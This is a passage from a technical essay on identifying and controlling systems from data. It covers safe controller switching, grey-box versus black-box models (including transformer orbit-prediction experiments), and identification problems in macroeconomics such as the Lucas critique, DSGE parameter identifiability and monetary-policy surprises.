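Another variant kept the connected controller until its cost exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 4 helped somewhat, while thresholds of 6, 30 and 150 all led to a single switch and peaks in the tens. On this plant, starting from rest, the cost of the gain of 2 can't exceed 5, whatever the record, so with any threshold above 5 the algorithm never abandons that gain once it has connected it. That limit comes from the plant's equation, so choosing the threshold well again requires knowledge of the plant.

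Jin, Chang and Safonov give older data less weight in the cost, so that the algorithm detects sooner when a slow or infrequent change in the plant has made the connected controller unstable. In *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov extend the stability result from a finite list to a continuous range of controllers.

The informativity approach of van Waarde and colleagues, by contrast, accepts a controller only if it works on every plant that fits the data. This test would have rejected the gain of 0.5, but it requires assumptions about the class of plants.

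### Changing controllers in safe steps

*Safe switching* limits how far a new controller may differ from one that already works. This guards against a general weakness of adaptive control that Anderson describes. A model identified under one controller is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a controller change based on that model may destabilise the plant.

The usual measure of difference is the *ν-gap* (nu-gap), a distance between 0 and 1 that Glenn Vinnicombe developed for comparing plants by how they behave under feedback. Every stable loop has a stability margin on the same scale, equal to 1 divided by the loop's largest amplification of disturbances at the plant's input and output. A controller designed for a model also stabilises the real plant if the ν-gap between model and plant is smaller than the controller's margin with the model. Likewise, replacing a controller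 keeps the loop stable if the ν-gap between the old and new controllers is smaller than the current margin.

For two constant positive gains g and g′, the ν-gap is

|g − g′| / √[(1 + g²)(1 + g′²)]

On the plant dy/dt = y + u with a gain of 2, the margin is 0.32. The ν-gap between gains of 2 and 0.5 is 0.6, so the rule would have blocked the switch that Dehghani and colleagues observed. The rule allows any new gain between 1 and 7. The lower limit is exactly where the loop becomes unstable. The upper limit is conservative, since every gain above 1 stabilises this plant, but the operator can reach higher gains in steps by moving to a gain below 7 and measuring the margin again.

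The operator has to estimate the margin from data. In *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009) developed tests to verify, before anyone connects a proposed controller, that it will stabilise the plant. The tests use a limited amount of possibly noisy data, such as the loop's measured frequency response. Unlike the purely model-free version, they also need a known controller that already stabilises the plant. Wang and Safonov add that the ν-gap may be a poor measure for plants with uncertain poles or zeros near the boundary of stability, such as power grids with lightly damped oscillations.

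The *windsurfing* approach also moves in small steps, but it improves the model along the way. A beginner on a windsurfer first makes slow, gentle corrections and reacts faster only after learning how the board responds. Similarly, the operator starts with a slow controller based on a simple model, then raises the *bandwidth*, the range of frequencies to which the loop responds. After each step, the operator compares the loop's behaviour with the model's prediction. If they do not match, the operator fits a better model to the new data before going on. The operator stops when the data no longer support a faster controller.

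The plant in the Rohrs counterexample, whose loop becomes unstable at a feedback gain of about 17, shows how this could work. At a gain of 0.25, the designer's first-order model predicts that deviations die out at a rate of 1.5, and the true rate is 1.6. At 0.5, the predicted rate is 2.0 and the true rate is 2.4. At 1, the predicted rate is 3.0 and the true rate is 5.7, so the model is clearly missing something, although the loop is still far from unstable. An operator who ignored this mismatch and raised the gain to 4 would expect a rate of 9 but get strong oscillations that die out at a rate of only 3.6.

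Kosut (2001), who helped originate the approach, considers running the new controller the final test of a model built for control design, and notes that this is usually when new mistakes are found. Changing the controller in small steps makes it likely that the operator finds them while the loop is still stable.

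## Black-box and grey-box models, and whether prediction is understanding

An operator who raises the gain in small steps keeps a simple model as long as its predictions match the loop's behavior. A match shows that the model is good enough for the present controller. It may also show that the model describes how the plant works, but that depends partly on where the model's equations came from.

### Three models of one heated room

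A *white-box* model takes its equations from physics and its constants from drawings and material tables. For a room, the simplest version is

C·dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + P

where T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, P the heating power, C the room's heat capacity and R the thermal resistance of its walls. A *grey-box* model keeps this equation but fits R and C to recorded temperatures. A *black-box* model, such as a neural network, predicts the next temperature from past temperatures, heating and weather, and makes no claim about the mechanism.

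The equation with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 can be either a grey-box or a black-box model. If a and b are just two fitted numbers, it is a black-box model. If they come from the heat equation, then a = exp(−Δ/(RC)), where Δ is the length of a step, and b/(1 − a) is proportional to R. Someone can then work out what better insulation would do, which they couldn't do from the fitted numbers alone. Doubling R raises a to 0.95, and an extra unit of power eventually warms the room by 10 degrees instead of 5.

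Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, compare the three types for buildings.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Detailed knowledge of the building | Simplified equations and some data | Often a lot of data, covering all operating conditions |
| Outside the observed range | Reasonable while the equations hold | Reasonable while the equations hold | No guarantee |
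| Parameters | Physical quantities | Physical quantities, if the equations are right | No individual meaning |

They also trained a neural network for sequences on a real building's records. It fitted the training data better than a resistance-capacitance model like the one above, yet it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. People heat in winter and cool in summer, so the records contain little data on heating in July. To fix this, they built a hybrid in which a small linear module models heating, cooling and heat losses, and a neural network running in parallel models the rest. This structure guarantees that more heating raises the predicted temperature. On three-day forecasts the hybrid was up to 40 percent more accurate than the resistance-capacitance model, and on validation data it was about as accurate as the unconstrained network.

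### The argument from prediction

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Newton later explained why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, describe the hope that large neural networks will go the same way, from predicting sequences to grasping what generates them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model that predicts new data accurately has captured a real regularity.
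2. It could hardly do so unless its internal variables corresponded to the plant's mechanism.
3. A model that contains the mechanism stays accurate when someone changes the controller or the conditions.
4. Staying accurate under such changes is what understanding a plant amounts to.

The claim about regularities is true, but the regularity may belong to the feedback loop rather than the system being controlled. When the controller's gain was 1, a model in which the heater has no effect fit the room's data as well as the true model did.

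The last premise is roughly a definition, and a reasonable one. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall the philosophers' example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length or the reverse, but only the height explains the length of the shadow. Intervening shows the difference, because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while shading the ground does not change the pole. The two remaining premises, in the middle of the argument, are both weak.

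### Identical predictions from different interiors

Suppose a more detailed model of the room has two state variables, the air temperature p and the wall temperature q, both measured from a constant outdoor temperature:

p(t+1) = 0.6·p(t) + 0.3·q(t) + 0.5·u(t)

q(t+1) = 0.1·p(t) + 0.8·q(t)

Only the air has a thermometer. Now define v = 0.25p + 0.75q and w = 0.75p − 0.75q. The same model becomes

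v(t+1) = 0.9·v(t) + 0.125·u(t)

w(t+1) = 0.5·w(t) + 0.375·u(t)

and the air temperature is v + w. In the first version, air and walls exchange heat. In the second, there are two stores of heat that never interact. For any input, from matching starting states, both give exactly the same air temperature at every step.

This works for every linear model. If x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) and y(t) = C·x(t), with A, B and C now matrices, then any invertible matrix S defines new variables z = S·x. The model written in z has matrices SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹, and it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Input-output data alone therefore can't be used to distinguish between these internal descriptions.

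A grey-box modeller might choose a version with air and walls because it looks like physics, but more than one such version makes the same predictions. Replacing the coefficients 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.15 also leaves every prediction unchanged, because the air temperature depends only on their product. The two versions differ in where the heat goes. In the original, the air moves 30 percent of the way towards the wall temperature and 10 percent towards the outdoor temperature at each step. In the other, both figures are 20 percent.

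The disagreement matters once someone alters the room. In both versions, an extra unit of power eventually warms the air by 2 degrees. If the owner completely insulates the air from the walls, the same extra power warms it by 5 degrees in one version and 2.5 in the other. A thermometer in the wall would show which version is right, as would data from days when the outdoor temperature changes.

### Two plants that strong feedback tells apart

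A model can also pass every test in open loop and fail once a controller acts on it. Consider the plants

1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

where s again stands for differentiation with respect to time. The second plant has an extra lag of a tenth of a time unit. If the input steps from 0 to 1, both outputs rise to 1 and never differ by more than 0.08. With a little measurement noise, few people would bother to model the lag.

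Under feedback with a gain of 1, the two plants still behave alike. At a gain of 100, the first moves smoothly to its new value, and deviations decay at a rate of 101. The second overshoots by 58 percent and oscillates, and the oscillations decay at a rate of only 5.5. Adding a further lag of 0.02 time units to the second plant would change its open-loop response by less than 0.02 but would make the loop unstable at that gain.

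Two models can also differ greatly in open loop but behave almost the same under feedback. Under a constant input, the output of 1/s grows forever, while that of 1/(s + 1) settles. With a feedback gain of 100, their closed-loop outputs differ by only about 1 percent. Open-loop accuracy is therefore neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. Whether a model is good enough depends on the controller, as Anderson says of identified models in general.

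### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known test of the premise about internal variables comes from astronomy. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

They then tested what the network had learned by retraining it on small new tasks. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should generalise from a few examples according to the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. In 100 such tasks, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r²,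 but the search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One included cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When a simple method was given the true state, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions for all five samples.

A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so that mass, which is a factor in the force, isn't identifiable from position data. But Vafa and colleagues included two known force values from each test system in the retraining data, leaving mainly the effect of distance to be inferred. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of comparably heavy bodies, whose masses can be identified from their orbits, and again got a nonsensical law.

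Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained on game records almost always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. Training on next moves rewards a network only for tracking the features of the board that affect the next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors no longer accumulated. The network's representation then depended on how many past positions it could use.

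| Past positions available | Forces recoverable from the network (R²) | Shape of the ellipse recoverable (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done, while the one given two positions computed forces. This is good evidence that transformers can represent Newtonian mechanics, but it weakens the argument that accurate prediction shows understanding. The ellipse network predicted better, because a long history averages out noise. The other network represented forces because its designers had built in the grey-box assumption that two positions are enough.

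For one planet and a fixed sun, ellipses and forces are also equivalent descriptions of the motion, much like the two versions of the heated room. They stop being equivalent when a second heavy planet passes by, because its pull can be added to the sun's but there is no similar way to combine ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models will generalise better to such unfamiliar cases.

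### Accurate forecasts that move the wrong way

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, tested whether forecasting models correctly predict the effects of interventions, using records of real controlled systems, including greenhouses, heated buildings and intensive-care patients. They listed 21 effects whose direction is known, such as that a drug that constricts blood vessels raises blood pressure. They changed one planned input at a time and measured how often the forecast moved in the right direction, a score on which guessing would get 0.5.

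Averaged over five datasets, the designs scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The most accurate design was at or below chance on four of the five. The designs did well only on district heating, because the recorded data there already move in the right direction. For example, opening a valve increases the flow. In intensive care, most designs scored below 0.5. Doctors give the drug when blood pressure is low, so high doses accompany low pressure in the records. This is Friedman's thermostat again, and fitting the same records more closely doesn't remove the problem.

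Zhang and colleagues then penalised forecasts that moved the wrong way for 12 of the 21 effects. The score on those 12 rose above 0.99 with no loss of accuracy. But among the nine effects left out of the penalty, most of the drug effects stayed below chance, and three effects moved further from the right direction. The network had learned the signs it was given, but the penalty did not constrain the size of even those effects.

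### What a black box can do, and what a grey box can get wrong

Black-box models can still be useful for control. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that weak interpretability is tolerable if a model's simulations are accurate and respond properly to the controller's actions. The self-tuning regulator reached the ideal gain with a wrong model, and a single rich recording of the plant's behavior can replace a model. Schoellig and colleagues list conditions under which predictive control based on such recordings keeps a plant stable and within its limits. Model-free reinforcement learning requires even less prior knowledge, but it needs a lot of data and has no built-in guarantee.

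Errors in grey-box models can be easy to miss because the parameters have physical names. Suppose someone uses a single equation to model the room with air and walls, choosing a = 0.75 and b = 0.5 to match both the immediate and the eventual effect of heating. If the room has been warmed by 2 degrees, the model predicts that 0.11 degrees of that warming will remain ten steps after the heater goes off. The true figure is 0.44, because the walls are still warm. The heat capacity calculated from a = 0.75 is not that of the air or the walls.

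Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, note that it is often unclear which simplified equations to choose. In a building with three connected zones, their hybrid models were 17 to 35 percent more accurate than every other physically consistent method. They were also more accurate than the unconstrained neural networks, so adding correct knowledge does not have to reduce accuracy.

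Data can sometimes yield the equations as well. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network trained on orbits. Its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so the data had to supply only the law of force. Vafa and colleagues' own formula search succeeded when it was given the true state. Finding an equation is much easier once someone has chosen the right variables.

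### Criteria for understanding

A workable standard should therefore be based on what a model gets right when something changes. It need not require a particular set of internal variables, because models that give the same predictions for every possible intervention differ only in notation. It also doesn't require brevity, although Posner and colleagues observe that people value explanations that cover many observations with few principles. A huge network could therefore meet all the criteria below without anyone being able to say why it works.

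To test whether a model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, the operator varies an input independently of the output and compares the measured effect with the predicted one, in both size and direction. Forecasting what happens under the usual controller cannot replace this test. The same applies to economic models fitted to data from periods when policy reacted to the economy.

A test of whether a model transfers to new conditions should use data from conditions missing from the training data. For the heated room, that could mean fitting the model to winter data and testing it on summer data. Testing on randomly chosen hours would be too easy, because every test hour would have close neighbours in the training set.

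*Knowing where the model fails.* A model should come with a record of the inputs, frequencies and controllers it has been checked for. Suppose an engineer has tested 1/(s + 1) only with signals slower than 2 radians per second, where the neglected lag of 0.1 changes the size of the response by 2 percent at most. A gain of 100 would make the loop respond at frequencies around 50 times higher, so the engineer would have reason to distrust the predicted smooth response even without knowing about the lag. Some learning methods calculate error bounds, which help in regions with little data. But these bounds depend on the assumed form of the model, and Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian regression becomes overconfident when that form is wrong.

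## Identifying an economy from aggregate time series

An engineer who doubts a model can vary an input and observe the response, but macroeconomists mostly have to work with short historical records. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022) uses US data from 1956 to 2018, which provide 251 usable quarterly observations of seven series: output, consumption, investment, wages, inflation, hours worked and the interest rate. In the heated-room example, estimating b to within about 10 percent took 100 steps, even with only two unknown constants and an input that varied freely.

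A central bank sets its interest rate in response to inflation and employment, which hides the rate's effects in the data, just as Friedman's thermostat hides the furnace's. Statistical agencies also revise output figures for years, so the final record doesn't show what policymakers saw when they acted. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that a standard policy rule gives quite different interest rates with the original figures than with the revised ones. Waiting for more data helps less than it would with a motor, because the economy keeps changing and early observations become a poorer guide to how it behaves now.

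### Restrictions that were hard to believe

Some economic models of the 1960s and 1970s had hundreds of equations, and their builders identified them largely by leaving variables out of individual equations. In the textbook example, if weather shifts the supply of grain but hardly affects demand, it can be left out of the demand equation, and changes in the weather then trace out the demand curve.

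Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called the identification claimed for the large models "incredible". His best-known example is the American demand equation for coffee. The temperature in Brazil can belong in that equation even though it has no effect on American tastes, because Americans who read about a frost there may stockpile coffee before the price rises. One large model of the US economy treated more than 90 variables as determined outside the system. By Sims's account, many of them, perhaps most, were treated this way by default, including the Federal Reserve's discount rate, which the Fed sets partly in response to the economy. Sims (1982) added that such restrictions are mainly simplifications, which may be useful for forecasting but can't identify a model because they aren't prior knowledge.

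He also objected to restrictions on lags. Data from a feedback loop without a test signal can sometimes be informative, but only if the user knows exactly how many past values matter, and nobody knows this about an economy. Expectations make identification even harder, because economists can't observe them and they may not vary enough to provide excitation. If a firm hires one quarter ahead and changes in demand are unpredictable, its forecast of demand is always the same, and so is its hiring. No record of the firm's behaviour, however long, can then show how it would respond if its forecast changed.

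As an alternative, Sims proposed the *vector autoregression*, or VAR, which predicts every variable from past values of all of them:

y(t) = A₁·y(t−1) + … + A₄·y(t−4) + v(t)

Here y(t) is the column of variables, the A's are matrices of fitted numbers, and v(t) contains the prediction errors. With seven series, four lags and constants, the model has 203 coefficients. This black-box model forecasts well for its simplicity. Stock and Watson list four tasks for this branch of economics: describing data, forecasting, inferring structure and analysing policy. Leamer (1985) assumed that VARs were useful for describing data and forecasting, but questioned the causal conclusions their users drew.

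The prediction errors for different variables are correlated, which makes it difficult to separate their causes. Suppose a VAR for output and the interest rate leaves errors with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.3. If the central bank reacts to output within the quarter and output reacts to the bank only later, a policy surprise has no immediate effect on output. If instead the bank reacts late and output reacts at once, a one-point surprise in the interest rate raises output by 0.3 within the quarter. Both assumptions fit the data equally well, so the choice between them has to come from outside the data. With seven variables, separating the errors into seven independent causes takes 21 such assumptions. Sims had removed many doubtful restrictions from the forecasting model, but answering causal questions still required some.

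### Two theories with the same fit

Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, showed that the ambiguity can extend to whether policy works at all. A small example contains the whole argument. Let U be unemployment's distance from its normal rate, π inflation, and πᵉ the inflation people expected a quarter earlier, and suppose that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment:

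U(t) = 0.8·U(t−1) − 0.5·[π(t) − πᵉ(t)] + v(t)

Suppose also that the central bank controls inflation directly and lets it follow

π(t) = 0.3·π(t−1) + e(t)

where v and e are random and unpredictable. People who know this expect inflation of 0.3·π(t−1). Substituting that into the first equation gives

U(t) = 0.8·U(t−1) − 0.5·π(t) + 0.15·π(t−1) + v(t)

Another economist might take the last equation as the basic law and believe inflation lowers unemployment whether or not anyone expects it. Both theories have the same errors in every quarter, so no amount of data from this regime can distinguish them.

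The two theories imply completely different policies. Under the second theory, the bank should set π(t) = 0.3·π(t−1) + 1.6·U(t−1). This rule cancels the predictable part of unemployment and makes its standard deviation 40 percent lower than it would be under steady inflation. Under the first theory, people can predict what the rule will do, so it makes inflation swing without affecting unemployment. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent explains that such a pair of models exists under very general conditions for any two series from an economy under a single policy regime.

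The *Lucas critique*, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that a relation estimated under one policy regime can shift when the regime changes, because decisions depend on expectations and expectations depend on policy. Suppose the surprise theory is true, so that permanently higher inflation has no long-run effect on unemployment. An economist who fits the last equation would still conclude that one extra percentage point of inflation permanently lowers unemployment by (0.5 − 0.15)/0.2 = 1.75 points. If the bank acts on this estimate and makes inflation more persistent, raising its persistence from 0.3 to 0.9, people learn to expect the change. Re-estimating the equation then gives a coefficient of 0.45 on last quarter's inflation instead of 0.15, and the apparent long-run gain drops to 0.25 points.

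Tests of the theory can fail for the same reason. Sargent describes a 1967 test by Robert Solow and James Tobin that assumed the weights people put on past inflation add up to one. In the example where people put a weight of 0.3 on last quarter's inflation, a tester who made that assumption would conclude that each point of expected inflation lowers unemployment by 0.35 points, when it doesn't lower it at all.

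Data from two regimes would show which theory is right, much as data from two gains identified the heated room. If the coefficient changes when the policy rule changes, the surprise theory is right. But countries rarely change regimes, and when they do, other things usually change too. Lucas's argument also doesn't establish how large the shift would be, and it may be small when a policy change is modest or people hardly notice it.

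One early response was to let expectations adjust within existing models, as *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did with versions of two working models. Building new models was the more lasting response.

### Parameters that cannot be separated

*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models are the grey-box models of macroeconomics. They represent households and firms that plan ahead and optimise, subject to random shocks. The modeller estimates constants that describe tastes and technology, hoping that these will stay the same when policy changes. If they do, and if the data can determine them, the models would meet Lucas's critique.

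Aggregate time series often can't determine all the parameters of an economic model. In many of these models, inflation responds to demand with a strength κ that depends on how easily customers switch between products and on how costly it is for firms to change prices. Ivashchenko and Mutschler (2019) point out that infinitely many combinations of these two parameters give the same κ. In a small model often used for such tests, a demand elasticity of 10 with a price-stickiness parameter of 53.7 gives κ = 0.33, and so does an elasticity of 5 with a parameter of 23.9. This is the same product problem as in the heater dial example, and many studies estimate only κ.

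A less obvious failure in the same model involves the central bank. The bank sets its interest rate from last quarter's rate, inflation, output (net of government spending) and a random shock. Qu and Tkachenko (2012) traced out a whole curve of policy rules that imply the same variances and correlations at every lag. Two of them are:

| | Response to inflation | Response to output | Weight on last quarter's rate | Variance of the policy shock |
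|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rule 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The first bank fights inflation and almost ignores output. The second gives inflation and output equal weight and, in the long run, raises its interest rate by slightly less than inflation rises. Economists have argued for decades about which kind of bank the Federal Reserve was in the 1970s.

The data can't distinguish the two rules for the same reason that a simple controller can make a plant impossible to identify, except that here the plant makes the controller impossible to identify. Only two independent sources drive the interest rate, inflation and net output in this model, so an exact relation holds among the three. Under the first rule, the interest rate always equals 3.17 times inflation minus 2.77 times net output. Adding a small multiple of that relation to the first rule and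 rescaling gives the second.

Komunjer and Ng (2011), in *Dynamic Identification of Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, worked out general conditions for identifying such models from averages, variances and correlations. The paper's supplement applies these conditions to the model of Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters (2007), a standard description of the US economy. That model has 41 unknown parameters and needs five further restrictions. The five that Smets and Wouters imposed do not identify it from variances and correlations alone. It can be identified by restricting average hours, average inflation, two curvature parameters and one more quantity, for instance the rate at which capital wears out. Averages in the data can supply the first two restrictions, and Smets and Wouters had already fixed the other three, so their version is identified in principle once averages are used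 as well. Another well-known model with 18 parameters needed four more restrictions, while a model of emerging economies with 13 needed none.

Researchers commonly deal with the problem by fixing some parameters and putting prior distributions on the rest. In a 2009 draft, *Dynamic Identification of DSGE Models*, Komunjer and Ng argue that an informative prior does not help where the data contain no information. The estimate will look precise but will only reflect the prior.

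Passing the test in theory may not be enough either. In "Back to Square One" (2009), Fabio Canova and Luca Sala studied *weak identification*, in which the true parameters fit best but very different ones fit almost as well. Adolfson and Linde (2016) likewise found the data more informative about some parameters than others, and had more trouble getting estimates to converge when the search started far from the true values.

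### A standard model tested on its own output

McDonald and Shalizi asked how much data it would take to estimate the Smets–Wouters model if it were exactly true. They estimated 36 of its parameters from US data and used the result to simulate an economy whose structure never changed. Then they tried to recover the parameters from increasing amounts of simulated data, from 25 years to 275, and repeated this 100 times. They started each search at the true values, which real users don't know.

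Forecasts stopped improving once the record was about 100 years long, when they were still slightly worse than forecasts made with the true parameters. Many parameters were estimated well, but the estimates of others converged to wrong values or never converged. The parameter describing how labour supply responds to wages was estimated about 93 percent too low, and the data contained essentially no information about how far wages follow past inflation. In one long simulation, a set of wrong parameters fit the data better than the parameters with the best long-run fit until about 12,000 years of quarterly data had accumulated.

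I think some of this comes from the difficulty of the numerical search, since a well-behaved estimator should not converge to a value 93 percent too low when it can start from the true value. That explanation doesn't help someone who has to use the same search on real data.

In their other test, they mislabelled the data, entering hours worked as investment, inflation as consumption, and so on, through all 5,039 possible rearrangements of the seven series. They estimated each version on the first 200 quarters and forecast the remaining 51. About 38 percent of the rearrangements forecast better than the correct labelling by one measure of average error, and about 51 percent by another.

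These numbers reflect badly on the model, but they don't prove that it contains nothing true about the economy. The forecast period runs from 2006 to 2018, so a single financial crisis has a large effect on the results. On the data used for estimation, no rearrangement did better than the correct labelling once the priors were taken into account, though 19 percent came within 10 percent of it. When McDonald and Shalizi scored the forecasts by the probability the model gave to what happened, only 8 percent of rearrangements did better than the correct labelling. I find it more damaging that, in their tests, many parameters that supposedly describe tastes and technology hardly changed when the series were swapped, which suggests that their values came mostly from the priors.

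Poor forecasts alone are weak evidence against a structural model. As McDonald and Shalizi recount, Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak attributed the poor forecasts to good policy, which leaves little that anyone could predict. This is plausible for inflation, but it doesn't explain why vector autoregressions (VARs) forecast much better on the same data.

McDonald and Shalizi also found correlations of up to 0.43 between estimates of the policy rule and estimates of tastes and technology. They take this to mean that the Lucas critique remains unresolved. But the policy rule never changed in their simulations, so the correlations show only that estimation errors in one part of the model spread to the other.

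### Policy surprises as test signals

Economists can also look for policy changes made for reasons unrelated to the economy and use them as test signals. In 1989 Christina and David Romer read the Federal Reserve's records to find such episodes. In 2004 they took the interest-rate changes the Fed intended at its meetings from 1969 to 1996, removed whatever its staff's forecasts could explain, and treated the remainder as surprises. A surprise rise of one percentage point lowered industrial production by about 4.3 percent after roughly two years.

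This assumes that the staff forecasts contain everything about the economy that the Fed was reacting to. If the Fed also acted on worries that the forecasts left out, part of what follows a "surprise" is the trouble the Fed expected rather than an effect of the surprise.

Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2018) used a much narrower window, measuring how interest rates in financial markets moved in the 30 minutes around each Fed announcement. Little else happens in that time, so reverse causation is not a serious concern. They found that inflation-adjusted interest rates moved nearly one for one with ordinary rates for several years ahead, while expected inflation barely moved. So monetary policy has real effects, at least on interest rates. But private forecasters raised their growth forecasts after surprise tightenings. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that the announcements, which serve as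 the test signal, also gave people information about the economy. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson have since argued that the Fed and the forecasters were both reacting to earlier public news.

Estimates of the effect on output still differ widely. Valerie Ramey's 2016 survey lists peak falls in output or industrial production from about 0.6 to 5 percent for a one-point rise in the federal funds rate, and one study that found no clear fall. Olivier Coibion found that much of the gap between the Romers' estimate and the smaller ones from VARs came from the number of lags and the Fed's unusual policy of 1979 to 1982. He concluded that the true effect was probably in between.

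Such disagreement is almost inevitable because the surprises are so small. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points a quarter, and other factors cause output two years ahead to vary with a standard deviation of 2 percent. After 250 quarters, the typical error in the estimated effect of a one-point rise in the interest rate is 2/(0.1·√250), or about 1.3 percent of output. Larger surprises would reduce this error, but the central bank works hard to avoid surprising people.

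### From surprises to a new policy rule

A surprise shows what happens when the bank departs once from its usual rule, whereas the Lucas critique is about changing the rule. Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) found a way to work out the effects of a new rule from the effects of surprises, without a complete model. They assume that the economy is roughly linear and that people respond to current and expected future interest rates in the same way whether a rule or a surprise produces them. Under these assumptions, the right combination of surprises, all announced at the start, has the same effects as a new rule.

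Suppose a recession lowers output by 1 percent for two quarters while the central bank holds its interest rate steady. Suppose also that economists have estimated the effects of two kinds of surprise.

| Percent change in output | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession under the old rule | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rate one point higher in quarter 1 only | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Rate one point higher in quarter 2 only, announced in quarter 1 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
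| Recession under the new rule | −0.78 | −0.64 |

The new rule cuts the rate by half a point for each percent of lost output. The cuts can be found by solving two equations, without knowing why output responds as it does. They are 0.39 and 0.32 points, half of the losses that remain, as the rule requires.

With only the first kind of surprise, the economist could make the bank follow the rule in quarter 1 but not in quarter 2. Adding a fresh surprise in quarter 2 would make the bank match the rule then too, but Lucas's objection would apply, because people living under the new rule would have seen that cut coming. An exact answer needs a surprise for every horizon at which people look ahead. McKay and Wolf had two series of monetary surprises, so they chose the combination that came closest to each rule. How close it comes depends on the rule, but the economist can see the remaining gap.

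Surprises at different horizons can also distinguish between Sargent's two theories. In the unemployment example, suppose the bank announces one point of extra inflation for the next quarter. When that inflation arrives, unemployment falls by half a point if inflation matters whether or not people expect it, but does not change if only surprises matter. Sargent's result still holds for the two series by themselves, because neither contains the information in the announcement.

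The method fails where people respond to the rule itself. For example, if they use prices to guess what the central bank is doing, as in an earlier theory by Lucas, a new rule changes how they interpret the same prices. The method also would not cover a new rule that people don't believe.

### What machine learning adds

Large neural networks trained on many kinds of time series can now forecast a new series without being fitted to it. In 2024, Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar tested several on a standard collection of US macroeconomic data. The best were competitive with VARs and other established methods but not consistently better. A few hundred quarters of data may not contain much that a well-designed linear model fails to capture.

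A language model's past forecasting performance is also hard to measure when its training data includes the outcomes. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu reported in 2025 that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from before the end of their training data, and that instructions to ignore information after a given date did not reliably prevent this recall. A convincing test has to use data published after the model was trained, and collecting enough takes a long time at four observations a year.

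Better forecasts alone would not give better causal answers. In the unemployment example, a perfect forecaster makes the same predictions under both theories. If the bank changed its rule, the forecaster would keep using the old coefficient until it had seen enough of the new regime. Machine learning is more useful for constructing the surprises. Boragan Aruoba and Thomas Drechsel used it to extract information from the text of the documents Fed staff prepare before each meeting, as well as from the staff's numerical forecasts, and then removed from each interest-rate change the part this information could predict. The remainder is a cleaner test signal than the Romers had, though no larger.

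## Optimal experimentation by economic policymakers

Central banks produce few useful test signals because they try not to surprise anyone, but they could deliberately produce larger ones. Suppose a bank added a quarter of a percentage point to its interest rate or subtracted one, at random, every three months. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, ten years of this would measure the effect of a rate rise as precisely as 62 years of ordinary surprises. Whether such experiments are worthwhile depends on two opposing motives.

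### Doing less and learning more

William Brainard pointed out in 1967 that uncertainty about a policy's effect is a reason to do less. The cautious rule from the discussion of dual control follows the same logic. If the estimated effect is t standard errors from zero, the rule prescribes t²/(1 + t²) of the move that would be right if the estimate were exact. That is half the move for t = 1, 80 percent for t = 2 and 90 percent for t = 3.

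Policymakers learn more from larger moves, however. In 1972, Edward Prescott calculated that when only the size of the effect is unknown, this hardly changes the best policy unless the estimate is statistically insignificant. Wieland, in *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, added a second unknown constant and got a very different answer.

Wieland's simplest example shows why. A policymaker sets x and wants the outcome y to be zero. The true relationship is either y = 4 − x or y = −1 + x, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best setting is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. A policymaker who finds both equally likely and looks only one period ahead chooses 2.5, but at that setting both equations predict an outcome of 1.5. The outcomes therefore give no evidence about which equation is true, so the policymaker keeps choosing 2.5 and misses the target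 by 1.5 on average forever.

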